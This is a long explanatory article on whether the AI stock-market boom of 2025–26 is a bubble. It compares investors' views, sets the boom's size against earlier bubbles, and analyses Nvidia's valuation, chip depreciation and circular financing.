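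Dalio thinks this is what happened in 1929. Americans had bought shares on credit, interest rates rose, and borrowers sold to repay their debts. As prices fell, some defaulted, which left banks less able to lend, and the crash became a depression.

He sees similar weaknesses now. When he published the essay, loans secured on shares stood at a record $1.2 trillion, and the richest 10% of Americans owned nearly 90% of all shares, according to Roytburg's *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns the latest market boom* (2025). American households had about $150 trillion of wealth but less than $5 trillion of cash, Business Today reported in *‘Watch out for a burst’* (2025). A yearly tax of 1% to 2% on all of that wealth would come to $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion (Business Today gives a lower figure), and households would have to sell assets to pay most of it. However, no such broad tax was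 close to becoming law. California was considering a one-off 5% tax on billionaires, which would have forced far fewer sales.

If Dalio is right, the strong profits that reassure Loeb and Luria don't offer much protection. Investopedia's *'There's Definitely A Bubble' In Markets, Ray Dalio Says* quotes his argument that bubbles aren't burst by people waking up one morning and deciding that future profits will be too small. Finding out whether profits were large enough can take decades, but a lender can demand repayment this week. Nvidia's shares fell on the day Dalio's essay appeared, after an early jump, even though the company had just reported record quarterly revenue of $57 billion.

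But profits matter more than Dalio allows. A company that earns plenty of cash can pay its lenders without selling anything, which is why Loeb stresses how much of the AI build-out the companies fund themselves. Every share sold also has a buyer, so money doesn't leave the market just because somebody needed cash. The price depends on what buyers will pay, which depends partly on expected profits. Dalio's account fits a boom funded by loans much better than one funded by earnings. AI funding has been shifting from earnings towards loans, and much of the disagreement between Dalio and Loeb is about how far it has shifted.

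### From "don't sell" to "close"

Dalio had thought AI was a bubble for at least a year before he said it was close to bursting. In late October 2025 he told CNBC that bubbles pop only when monetary policy tightens, and that easing looked more likely, according to investingLive's *Dalio warns of swelling market bubble and ‘ticking time bomb’ U.S. deficit*. On 20 November he advised, "Don't sell just because there's a bubble." He recommended diversifying, and had suggested the month before that investors keep about 15% of their money in gold, according to Shibu's *Ray Dalio Says We’re in an AI Bubble* (2025). Staying in was good advice, since the S&P 500 rose by about 20% between the November interview and its record on 6 October 2026.

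Dalio did not move steadily from one position to the other. In the November interview, he put the market at about 80% of the way to a bubble like those of 1929 and 2000, according to Gill (2026), in *Ray Dalio Reportedly Says We’re 80% Into A Full-Blown ‘AI Bubble’*. By January he was describing AI as in the early stages of a bubble (Bove, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with 80%. In June he said that the market was "close to—not at" the levels of 1929 and 2000, and stressed that a bubble can form without bursting right away, since the two are separate events (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble*).

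In August Dalio agreed with Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, that this was the biggest investment bubble in American history. He also said that rising interest rates and a surge in the sale of new shares usually burst bubbles. A friend who ran an AI company had told Dalio that he expected a downturn and was therefore raising hundreds of millions of dollars to buy struggling rivals.

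Both triggers were much closer in October 2026 than a year earlier. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen from a little over 4% in November 2025 to about 5.3%. SpaceX had held its enormous IPO, and Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing theirs. Dalio's change of tone therefore looks consistent with his theory, since what he had said would burst the bubble had started to happen.

Higher yields also strengthen his argument that shares may return little over the next decade even without a crash. His charts compare the value of American shares with the amount of money in the economy, and that ratio was above its peaks in 1929 and 2000. Shares did very badly in the decade after each of those peaks. At today's ratio, the charts imply a low or middling single-digit percentage return a year over the next ten years, before inflation. An investor who believes this can do about as well or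 better with a government bond that pays 5.3%. But the pattern rests on a handful of cases, because there have been only about a dozen separate decades since 1900 and very few of them began with prices this high.

Dalio's warning has the same fault as Novogratz's advice, because "close" is not a date. A fall in a month would confirm it, and a fall in two years might too. In 1982 he also wrongly predicted a depression just before one of the longest rises in American share prices began, a mistake he has often described. Grantham has a similar problem. He warned of the Japanese, dot-com and housing bubbles before they burst, but he titled his memoir *The Making of a Permabear*, after the market term for someone who always expects a fall.

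### Doubts about who will profit

Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, called AI a "humongous bubble" in July 2026. He said that $1.4 trillion had gone into a general-purpose technology that would never arrive, and that the big companies were using the same technology to compete for the same two places at the top. He argued that most will lose heavily because none has an advantage that stops rivals from taking its customers. IWB's blog post relays these remarks from social media.

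His prediction about the technology is the weaker part. By the time he spoke, customers were already paying for the same few models to write software, analyse investments and do office work, which is fairly general use. But his point about the moat doesn't depend on that prediction, and a simple example shows why it matters. If two of the seven companies McNamee names will win, and each winning place is worth $1 trillion, all seven bids to win are worth $2 trillion together. If investors give each company a 50% chance, they will pay $500 billion per bid, or $3.5 trillion in all. That total is 75% too high, even though each price looks reasonable on its own.

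Evans had made the same point about competition in more detail in May. People used Windows because other people's programs ran on it, but customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, so he saw nothing to keep prices up. Mobile networks faced a similar problem. Their traffic grew many thousandfold over 25 years, yet most of their shares never returned to their 2000 level. Even Wood conceded that software developers have no loyalty and go wherever performance is best.

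The writer Sebastian Mallaby, also on the panel, called AI an "A+ technology" with a "C- business model". He said only about 5% of OpenAI's roughly 900 million users paid, and that leaked documents showed the company expected to burn through $660 billion by 2030. Yet Mallaby did not think there was a bubble overall. He expected some companies to collapse and others to do well, and he thought the shortage of chips justified the high prices of chipmakers' shares. McNamee's argument may therefore be a good reason to avoid some AI companies, but not all of them.

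Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before 2008 and became famous through *The Big Short*, disagrees with Loeb more directly. He has warned that demand for AI will cool and that the big technology companies won't earn a return on their investments. Nassim Taleb's best-known warning on the subject dates from January 2025, when Nvidia had just lost 17% in a day and he said that a fall two or three times as large would be quite possible. Neither warning helps much in deciding what to do in October 2026.

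### Where Novogratz stands between them

Novogratz agrees with Dalio that AI is in a bubble, and with Loeb that investors should buy. In November 2025 Dalio took nearly the same position as Novogratz, saying that there was a bubble, that it could rise a good deal further, and that investors shouldn't sell yet. But Novogratz thinks rising interest rates slow the rally, while Dalio sees them as the usual way a bubble ends.

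Loeb and Novogratz might buy the same share on the same day for different reasons. If it fell 40% while the company's profits held up, Loeb could keep it or buy more, because he thinks the profits justify the price, but Novogratz would need to have sold before the fall. Novogratz's position is the most demanding of the three, since he has to be right about the bubble and also about when to sell.

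| | No bubble (Loeb, Luria, Wood) | A bubble worth buying (Novogratz) | A bubble about to burst (Dalio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a bubble? | No, profits and demand support the prices | Yes, the biggest of our lifetime | Yes, a "classic" one |
| When does it end? | There is no crash to wait for, though shares can still fall | After a more spectacular phase, with no date given | Soon, when owners need cash, with no date given |
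| What should an investor do? | Own the shares | Buy, insure with puts and leave quickly | Diversify and hold some gold |
| What would prove the view wrong? | Customers don't pay enough to cover the spending, and profits fall | A crash that comes before the spectacular phase, or too fast to escape | Two or more years of high rates and heavy share sales without forced selling |

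## How the AI boom compares in size with earlier bubbles

When Novogratz calls AI the biggest bubble of our lifetime, he is claiming both that prices are too high and that the boom is larger than any since the 1960s, when he was born. The claim about size is easier to check, but the answer depends on whether one measures how much value shares gained, how much companies built, how much a few companies came to dominate the stock market, or how far prices rose above profits. AI leads on some of these measures but not on others.

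### The value that shares have gained

Nvidia's market value rose from about $420 billion when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to nearly $6 trillion in early October 2026. That gain of roughly $5.5 trillion is about the same as the combined gain of all the companies on the Nasdaq exchange between the end of 1995 and March 2000. But America now produces about three times as much in a year as it did then, so comparing each gain with annual national output at the time is fairer. Nvidia's gain equals about 17% of a year's output, and the Nasdaq's equaled about 55%.

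*The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68% of the S&P 500's value. The index was worth roughly $66 trillion, so those companies were worth about $32 trillion, or about a year of American economic output. If they made up a quarter of the index when ChatGPT appeared, they have gained about $23 trillion since, a little over 70% of a year's output.

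American homes gained about $10 trillion in value between 2000 and 2006, according to the Federal Reserve, also around 70% of a year's output. Japan's boom was larger relative to its economy. Companies on the main section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange gained about ¥400 trillion in market value between 1985 and 1989, roughly what Japan produced in a year, and land prices also soared.

The crypto booms were far smaller. The data site CoinMarketCap valued all cryptocurrencies at about $830 billion in January 2018 and $3 trillion in November 2021. Those booms added value equal to about 4% and 12% of American output, and people all over the world shared the gains. Crypto therefore never came close to being the biggest bubble of our lifetime, which Novogratz had once said it would be.

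The AI figure is rough because it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and foreign chipmakers but includes the whole value of companies that earn much of their money outside AI. Higher profits also explain part of the $23 trillion, so it would be wrong to call all of it a bubble.

### Where the 3.6% comes from

Michael Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026), a post in a technology newsletter, includes a chart of "peak investment" as a share of American GDP. The figures are 3.6% for AI, 2.2% for railways, 1.1% for internet and telecom, and 0.5% for electrification.

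These figures are all averages over several years, not peaks. The 3.6% is the yearly average that Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects for 2025 to 2032 in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He expects investment to total $10.3 trillion over that period. The railway figure is an average for 1870 to 1890 and the telecom figure is an average for 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*.

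Railway investment came in bursts, so its comparison with AI depends on whether average or peak spending is used. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* reproduces in Chinese an interview in which Van Nieuwerburgh said that railway investment passed 4% of GDP in some years. *美银Hartnett：2000年3月“科网泡沫”峰值前6个月* reports that Michael Hartnett, chief investment strategist at Bank of America, puts the railway peak at about 5% and expects the hyperscalers to reach 3.5% to 4% in 2027. Railway investment was therefore probably larger at its peak, but AI investment will be larger on average if the forecast comes true.

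Van Nieuwerburgh based the forecast on an estimated cost of about $41 billion for each gigawatt of power a data centre campus can draw, and on a scenario in which developers eventually complete 300 of about 527 planned gigawatts, or 57%. Parekh cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of planned American capacity is credible. If that share applied to the plans Van Nieuwerburgh counted, and spending fell in proportion, AI investment would average about 2.2% of GDP, the same as the railways.

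The two figures also cover different things. The railway figure leaves out locomotives and carriages, but chips and other computing equipment make up about two thirds of the AI figure. Data centre buildings and their power supply alone would average about 1.2% of GDP.

Actual spending has so far been lower than the forecast average. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the hyperscalers' capital expenditure at 1.4% of GDP in 2025, slightly above the 1.2% that telecom reached in 2000. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that five large companies will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, or about 2.5% of GDP. Some of that money goes abroad. If 70% stays in America, the share the research group Epoch AI uses in its estimates, domestic spending will be about 1.8% of GDP.

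Housing investment was far larger, at 6.6% of GDP in 2005. Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, points out that AI investment is growing faster. He expects it to rise by 2.5 percentage points of GDP between 2023 and 2027, whereas housing took about a decade to rise by 2.2 points. A chart by the fund manager Vanguard shows AI investment rising by only about 1.1 points in its first three to four years, compared with eventual rises of about 1.2 points for telecom and 1.3 for railways. Slok puts the telecom rise at 0.4 points, so he and Vanguard are evidently counting different kinds of spending.

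### How much of the stock market is AI

By mid-2026 the ten companies that Bank of America calls the "AI Big 10" made up 41% of the S&P 500. Technology and telecom stocks reached about the same percentage in the dot-com boom, according to 中财网's *AI泡沫警报！十大巨头占标普41%* (2026). The companies on Bianco's longer list make up 49%, which is higher than every earlier peak in the bank's chart except the railways' 63% of the American market in 1881.

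These percentages depend heavily on which companies are counted. Bank of America includes Apple and Tesla, which mostly sell phones and cars, and Bianco includes eight utilities. Analysts also drew up the AI lists after many of the companies had risen, while the dot-com figure covers two whole sectors, including their failures. Comparing the technology sector then and now avoids that problem, and The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026) put the sector's share of the index in June well above dot-com levels.

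Concentration matters most to people who own index funds for diversification. Of every $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund in October, about $487 was in Bianco's 41 companies. If those companies' shares fell 40% and the rest didn't move, the fund would lose about 19%. But concentration is a poor test for a bubble. It wouldn't have revealed the housing bubble, because homes aren't part of a share index.

The AI boom ranks lower when measured by share prices relative to profits. Japanese shares traded at around 60 times earnings at the end of 1989, well above the multiples of the largest AI companies in October 2026.

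| Measure | Boom and date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value gained, as a share of a year's national output | Japanese shares, 1985–89 | about 100% | Tokyo Stock Exchange |
| | AI-linked shares, November 2022 to October 2026 | about 70% | calculated from Bianco |
| | US housing, 2000–06 | about 70% | Federal Reserve household accounts |
| | Nasdaq shares, 1995–2000 | about 55% | Nasdaq |
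| | Crypto, 2020–21 | about 12% of US output | CoinMarketCap |
| | Crypto, 2017 to January 2018 | about 4% of US output | CoinMarketCap |
| Investment in a single year, as a share of US GDP | Housing, 2005 (peak) | 6.6% | Slok |
| | Railways, before the 1873 crash (peak) | about 5% | 卜 |
| | AI, 2027 (forecast) | 3.1% to 4% | Slok; 卜 |
| | AI, 2025 (actual) | 1.4% | Slok |
| | Internet and telecom, 2000 (peak) | 1.2% | Slok |
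| Average yearly investment, as a share of US GDP | AI, 2025–32 (mostly forecast) | 3.6% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| | Railways, 1870–90 | 2.2% | EconoTimes |
| | Internet and telecom, 1996–2003 | 1.1% | EconoTimes |
| | Electrification | 0.5% | 许 |
| Share of the US stock market | Railways, 1881 | 63% | 卜 |
| | 41 AI-related companies, October 2026 | 49% of the S&P 500 | Bianco |
| | Technology and telecom, dot-com peak | about 41% of the S&P 500 | 中财网 |

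Novogratz is right if he means size in dollars, or the share of the American stock market tied to a single theme. But within his lifetime, Japanese shares gained more relative to the economy, and American housing took up more investment. The railway boom doesn't count against him because it happened before he was born.

### Julien Garran's figure of 17

In October 2025 Julien Garran, an analyst at the research firm MacroStrategy Partnership, said the AI bubble was 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times the size of the 2008 property bubble. He can't have been measuring share prices, because 17 times the Nasdaq's $5.5 trillion gain would be about $94 trillion, more than the whole S&P 500 is worth.

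Garran measures the effects of cheap borrowing. In *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy*, Goldstein traces the method to Knut Wicksell, a 19th-century Swedish economist. Under Wicksell's rule, capital goes to the right projects when the average company's borrowing rate is two percentage points above the economy's growth rate before adjusting for inflation. If the economy grows by 5% a year, companies should pay 7%. If they pay only 5%, a project that earns 6% will go ahead although it shouldn't. Garran estimates how much of national output has gone into such projects.

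His total includes houses, offices, venture capital and NFTs (a kind of digital collectible) as well as AI. Goldstein links the cheap borrowing to a decade of bond buying by the Federal Reserve, most of which came before ChatGPT. Calling the whole total an AI bubble is therefore misleading.

The comparison with the dot-com years is also weak. In 1999 American companies with middling credit ratings paid nearly 8% to borrow, while the economy grew by a little over 6%, so borrowing costs were close to Wicksell's rule. By this measure there was little excess in 1999, even though the Nasdaq rose 86% that year. Because the dot-com figure is so small, dividing today's total by it produces a large multiple.

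Garran also argued that language models had reached their limits, because GPT-5 had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4 and was hardly better. He thought nobody could build a commercially valuable app with them. He was wrong on both counts, since models improved greatly over the following year and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. His point that competitors can easily catch up has lasted better, but it is unrelated to the figure of 17, which is best ignored.

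### Why a very large boom need not be a bubble

If a new technology makes capital more productive, companies should quickly build a lot of the equipment that contains it. The Federal Reserve's *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (2026) illustrates this with a chart of two curves that relate an economy's capital to its output. The new technology moves the economy from the lower curve to the higher one, but only as companies accumulate that equipment.

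Suppose companies build data centres until the last one earns 10% a year. Better AI models then raise that return to 15%, so companies keep building until it falls back to 10%. If this takes them from $1 trillion of data centres to $3 trillion over five years, they spend an extra $400 billion a year, then only replace old equipment. Investment collapses in the sixth year although nobody has made a mistake. Chipmakers' shares could still crash if investors had expected the orders to continue, so suppliers' shares can be in a bubble even when their customers build the right amount.

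Prices offer some evidence on whether companies have built too much. Hartnett noted that railway freight rates fell by about 5% a year during the railway boom as capacity grew faster than demand, whereas chip prices were still rising in October 2026. The Bank of America Institute's *Funding AI infrastructure* puts total American investment by businesses and government, excluding housing, at 17.7% of GDP, only slightly above its long-term average. AI spending seems to be replacing some other investment as well as adding to the total.

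None of this guarantees investors a good return. EconoFact points out that railways and the internet both disappointed people at first, although the longer-term returns were sizeable. A railway that opened too early could wait a decade for passengers, but AI companies have less time because a chip that sits idle for three years is nearly worthless. According to Thornhill (2025), in *AI’s double bubble trouble*, the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren put the useful life of a chip for the most advanced work at about three years.

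### What a crash would do to the economy

AI supports the world economy through both investment and share prices, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) wrote for the International Monetary Fund in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. A crash would probably weaken both at once.

Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, uses a standard estimate that people spend about two cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $10 trillion fall would reduce spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. A 40% fall in Bianco's 41 companies would wipe out about $13 trillion and reduce spending by about $260 billion, though by rather less in America because foreigners own some of the shares. Each dollar of lost housing wealth reduces spending two or three times as much, and housing made up half of the wealth lost in the 2008 crisis.

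The fall in investment could do more damage. Slok blames the severity of the 2008 recession on the fall in housing investment, from 6.2% of GDP to 3.0% in less than three years. The much smaller fall in telecom investment led to the mildest recession since the Second World War. Slok thinks AI investment could fall about as fast as it rose. If it reached 3% of GDP and then halved, the direct loss would be 1.5% of GDP.

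However, part of that loss would fall on other countries. Epoch AI found that American investment in computers has closely tracked net imports of AI chips. GDP doesn't include imports, so if American companies cut their purchases of Taiwanese chips by $100 billion, investment and imports would both drop by $100 billion and American GDP would not change directly.

Lower spending and investment might therefore reduce American GDP by about 2%, before counting the effects of lost jobs and incomes. Garran expects a loss of 3% to 6%, according to Noble, who interviewed him. American output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when banks were failing. A 6% loss would probably require serious trouble at the banks again, and that depends on how much they have lent to finance the boom.

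## Whether AI shares are cheap for their earnings

Novogratz told his audience in Greenwich that AI-linked shares looked cheap relative to earnings. That was true of Nvidia, at least on analysts' forecasts. But much of the profit in AI comes from a few customers who are spending heavily before they know what they will earn, so that profit may not last.

### Nvidia and the market in October

Nvidia's shares hit a record of about $241 on 6 October. That was 34 times the company's earnings per share over the previous four quarters, according to Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*. Nvidia's median price-to-earnings ratio since 2014 has been higher, at 45.

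Duprey (2026), in *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*, put Nvidia's forward P/E at about 13 in early November, when the shares cost $186.64. That implies an expected profit of about $14.40 a share. At October's record share price, the same profit gives a forward P/E of about 17.

The S&P 500 was more expensive than that. Its forward P/E was 17.7 on 5 November, according to figures from the market commentator Charlie Bilello reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026). The index had been about 7% higher at its October record, so the ratio then was about 19. A dollar of Nvidia's expected profit cost investors less than a dollar of the average large company's, even though Nvidia's revenue was doubling every year.

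Relative to earnings, the largest AI shares in October 2026 were far cheaper than the leading technology shares of March 2000. At that time, Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic, traded at more than 100 times forward earnings, Microsoft at more than 50 and Intel at more than 40.

### What happened to the ratios next

By 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen 48% to $125.53. They then cost 15 times past profit, the lowest multiple since at least 2014, and 8.2 times forecast profit. Phillips found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, Nvidia's biggest customers, all traded at higher multiples of forecast profit.

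Nvidia's shares had recovered to $151.72 by early December. *NVIDIA Is Shockingly Cheap Right Now* (Jadeja, 2026) gives a forward P/E of roughly 8, but at that price the article's own profit forecast of $15.33 a share makes it nearly 10.

Nvidia's profit for the latest four quarters rose from about $7 a share to $8.39 during these weeks. But investors were no longer willing to pay 34 times earnings, so someone who bought on 6 October because the shares looked cheap had lost almost half their money by 20 November.

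Some of the fall was specific to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November, and news of an inquiry into its accounting followed. Huang had returned by 23 November (Estrada 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*). But the shares had already fallen 23% by 8 November, before either piece of news.

Analysts did not see the fall coming. Their average target for the share price dropped from $327 on 8 November to $239 by 4 December. It seems to have followed the price down, which is a reason to be careful with their profit forecasts too.

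### The profits behind the ratio

Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July, up 106% from a year earlier. In the next quarter it rose to $115.8 billion, above the company's forecast of $108 billion. Net profit that quarter was $65.3 billion, or about 56 cents per dollar of sales, an unusually high margin for a hardware company.

In August, Nvidia's management forecast that revenue would rise by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027. Analysts had expected 44%, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia’s Q2 FY27 revenue rose 106% year-on-year to $96.2 billion*. Management raised its forecast to about 75% in November, according to Kerravala's (2026) *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

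Most of this depends on spending by the hyperscalers. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that the five largest would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* estimated that the market had been expecting about $1 trillion for 2027, perhaps less. Kress also said that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's growth doubling, and that the only reason to expect less was a supply shortage.

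Profit forecasts for the wider market have also risen faster than prices. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) cites figures from Yardeni Research, an investment research firm. Between January and 21 October, expected profits rose 31% and the S&P 500 rose 13.3%, so the forward P/E fell 13.5%.

However, analysts tend to overestimate earnings. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reports a forecast by the data firm FactSet that S&P 500 companies will earn $427.70 a share in 2027, 17% more than in 2026. With the index near 7,370, that gives a forward P/E of about 17. Over the past 25 years, analysts' forecasts at the start of a year have been 5.9% too high on average, and correcting for that raises the ratio only to about 18. But some years were much worse, such as 2001, after the dot-com crash, when the forecasts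 were more than 30% too high.

### Ten years of profits instead of one

Robert Shiller popularised the *cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio*, or CAPE, which requires no forecast. It divides the price by average yearly profit over the past ten years, after adjusting for inflation. The average includes good and bad years, so a single boom can't make shares look cheap.

A rough calculation from companies' published profits puts the S&P 500's CAPE (its price divided by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years) at about 40 in early October 2026. It was 43 at the dot-com peak in March 2000 and has averaged about 17 since the 19th century.

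| | March 2000 | Early October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, forward P/E | over 100 | – | – |
| Nvidia, P/E on the past four quarters | – | 34 | 18 |
| Nvidia, forward P/E | – | about 17 | about 10 |
| S&P 500, forward P/E | about 25 | about 19 | about 17 |
| S&P 500, CAPE | 43 | about 40 | about 37 |

The two ratios give different results because profits have grown so much. The S&P 500's companies earned an average of about $200 a share over the past ten years, in today's money, and analysts expect them to earn more than twice that over the next year. If profits stay that high, CAPE makes shares look much more expensive than they are, but if profits fall back to their ten-year average, the forward P/E makes shares look much cheaper than they are.

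Nvidia is an extreme case. Its October share price was well over 100 times its average profit of the past ten years, but for most of that time it was a much smaller company that sold graphics cards to gamers, so those years are not a sensible basis for valuing it. For the whole market, CAPE is a more reasonable warning, but it is a poor guide to timing, since it has been above its long-run average for nearly all of the past 35 years.

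### One company's spending is another's profit

Oppenheimer and Berezin raised the main objection to Novogratz's claim, which is that AI may be in an earnings bubble. Because of the way companies account for chips, the boom itself could produce the profits that make AI shares look cheap.

Suppose a cloud company spends $60 billion on Nvidia's chips and spreads the cost over six years. At its latest margin, Nvidia makes about $34 billion in profit straight away, while the cloud company's profit falls by only $10 billion in the first year. Together they report about $24 billion more profit that year than they would have without the deal, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips.

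If the cloud company then stops buying, Nvidia's $34 billion profit disappears in the second year, but the cloud company still has to deduct $10 billion a year for another five years. Their combined profit falls from $24 billion above normal to $10 billion below it. Every figure is correct under normal accounting rules, but an investor who valued the two companies on their first-year profits would have paid far too much.

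If the earnings of a $100 share halve from $5 to $2.50, its P/E doubles from 20 to 40, and the price has to fall to $50 to bring the P/E back to 20. The price may well fall further, because investors usually pay a lower P/E for shrinking profits than for growing ones.

Duprey applied this to Nvidia in November. If analysts cut their profit forecasts by 30%, the forward P/E would rise from 13 to about 18, and a 40% cut would raise it to about 21. Halving the forecasts would have produced a P/E of about 34 at October's record price, but would produce about 20 at the early December price, only a little above the market's ratio. The objection was therefore much stronger when Novogratz spoke than two months later.

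Phillips makes a similar point about the low in November. Someone who bought Nvidia's shares at $125.53 would earn 10% a year if they trade at 20 times earnings in 2031 and profit grows by only 7.9% over the whole five years. That assumes profit doesn't fall, which is the point in dispute.

Of the eight technology companies that Phillips compared, only Micron had a lower forward P/E than Nvidia. Micron makes memory chips, a boom-and-bust business, and lost billions of dollars as recently as 2023. Shares in such companies often look cheapest near the top of a boom, because investors expect profits to drop. Nvidia's place next to Micron suggests that many investors had started to see Nvidia as a boom-and-bust company too.

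### How long the chips last

Accountants call the yearly deduction for equipment *depreciation*. A company has to estimate how many years the equipment will last, and a longer estimate raises its profit today.

Depreciating $60 billion of chips over six years reduces profit by $10 billion a year, compared with $20 billion a year over three. A cloud company that earns $50 billion before this charge and has a market value of $800 billion would have a profit of $40 billion and a P/E of 20 if it assumed the chips last six years. Assuming three years would lower its profit to $30 billion and raise its P/E to about 27, even though it bought the same chips and spent the same cash.

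If two thirds of the $1.3 trillion forecast for 2027 goes on chips and other computing equipment, as Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates imply, that equipment will cost about $870 billion. Writing it off over six years would add $145 billion to annual expenses, compared with $290 billion over three years. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made just under $400 billion of profit between them in 2025, so the estimate of how long the equipment will last greatly affects their P/Es. The chips they bought in earlier years increase that effect.

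Most hyperscalers assume their servers have a useful life of five or six years. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI was developing faster. In November 2025, Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic, and that the big companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

The evidence so far favours the hyperscalers. Kress said in August that every cloud company's Nvidia chips were fully in use, and older chips can still do simpler work. As long as computing is scarce, a five-year-old chip can earn money.

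But Nvidia also says that its new Vera Rubin system does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If that is even roughly true, a data centre with a limited power supply has a strong reason to replace old chips as soon as it can. Duprey mentions a report that Microsoft had decided not to extend its use of Oracle's cloud, which ran on older Nvidia chips. A six-year chip life therefore looks plausible during a shortage but optimistic after one, so a fall in demand would probably hurt the hyperscalers' profits through both lower revenue and faster depreciation.

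### Whether final users are paying

The best counterargument is that people and businesses are buying more and more AI. If their spending catches up with the cost of the data centres, the profits could last.

Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown very quickly. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Expert forecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

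That is still small compared with the spending. Depreciation on the chips the hyperscalers plan to buy in 2027 will be at least $145 billion a year, and buildings, electricity and staff will cost more on top. The hyperscalers also run AI in their own search engines and advertising, and rent computing to thousands of companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, AI revenue has to grow to several times its current level to justify the plans. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between February and late May, so this is possible, but nobody knows how long such growth will continue.

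Kress gave two other signs of demand, and neither is as reassuring as it sounds. She said cloud companies had more than $2 trillion of signed customer contracts still to fulfil. Much of that comes from AI developers that don't yet have the money to pay. OpenAI alone made up about 45% of Microsoft's backlog in January 2026.

She also said that venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding is spent on computing. That is about $280 billion of computing paid for by investors instead of customers. If they invest less, Nvidia will lose some sales even if people like the products.

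Nvidia does not depend only on the hyperscalers. Its other data centre customers bought $40 billion of equipment in the July quarter, compared with the hyperscalers' $49 billion. But many of them are *neoclouds*, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Kress acknowledged that some of the neoclouds' customers are hyperscalers, so the two groups are not fully separate.

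### What business customers gain

Businesses will keep paying for AI only if it saves or earns them money. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers and found that those with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. A widely quoted 2025 report from an MIT project said that 95% of organisations had earned nothing from their AI pilots, but it relied on a small number of interviews and surveys and counted only benefits that showed up quickly in profits.

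Both studies predate the AI agents that came into wide use in 2026. Anthropic's October IPO filing has more recent evidence, from the company's own heavy use of AI. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September, and each engineer was adding over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more profit, and few companies are as well placed to use AI as the ones that make it. But these changes are very large, and software is a big industry.

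Other customers are less sure. Griffin said in October that all of corporate America was looking at its bills from Anthropic and OpenAI and wanted to be certain of a gain in productivity, according to *对冲基金巨头掌门警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The same report says that Anthropic might spend up to $750 billion on computing over the next few years. To pay for that, it needs customers who are willing to spend much more.

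Some of the money may also come from other companies' profits. Shares in Adobe, which makes software for designers, were down 38% for the year by early December because investors feared that AI would make design work cheaper, according to MarketWatch. An index fund that owns both Nvidia and Adobe gains less from AI than an investor would expect from Nvidia's results.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

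Nvidia has also invested in companies that buy its chips. Critics call this circular financing, because the money can come back to Nvidia as sales.

Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, which spends the $10 billion on Nvidia's chips. At a 56% margin, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of profit. It is down $4.4 billion in cash, which it spent on making the chips, running the business and paying tax, and it owns $10 billion of shares. The shares will be a very good investment if the developer does well, but if it fails, Nvidia has to write off $10 billion, nearly twice the profit it reported.

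Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers by August. In *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, Tunguz values all its stakes in its customers at $101 billion and puts its total commitments at $581 billion. The $581 billion is a poor measure of how much Nvidia is helping customers, since it appears to include $279 billion of supplies that Nvidia has promised to buy. The risk with those supplies is instead that Nvidia will have to pay for parts it no longer needs.

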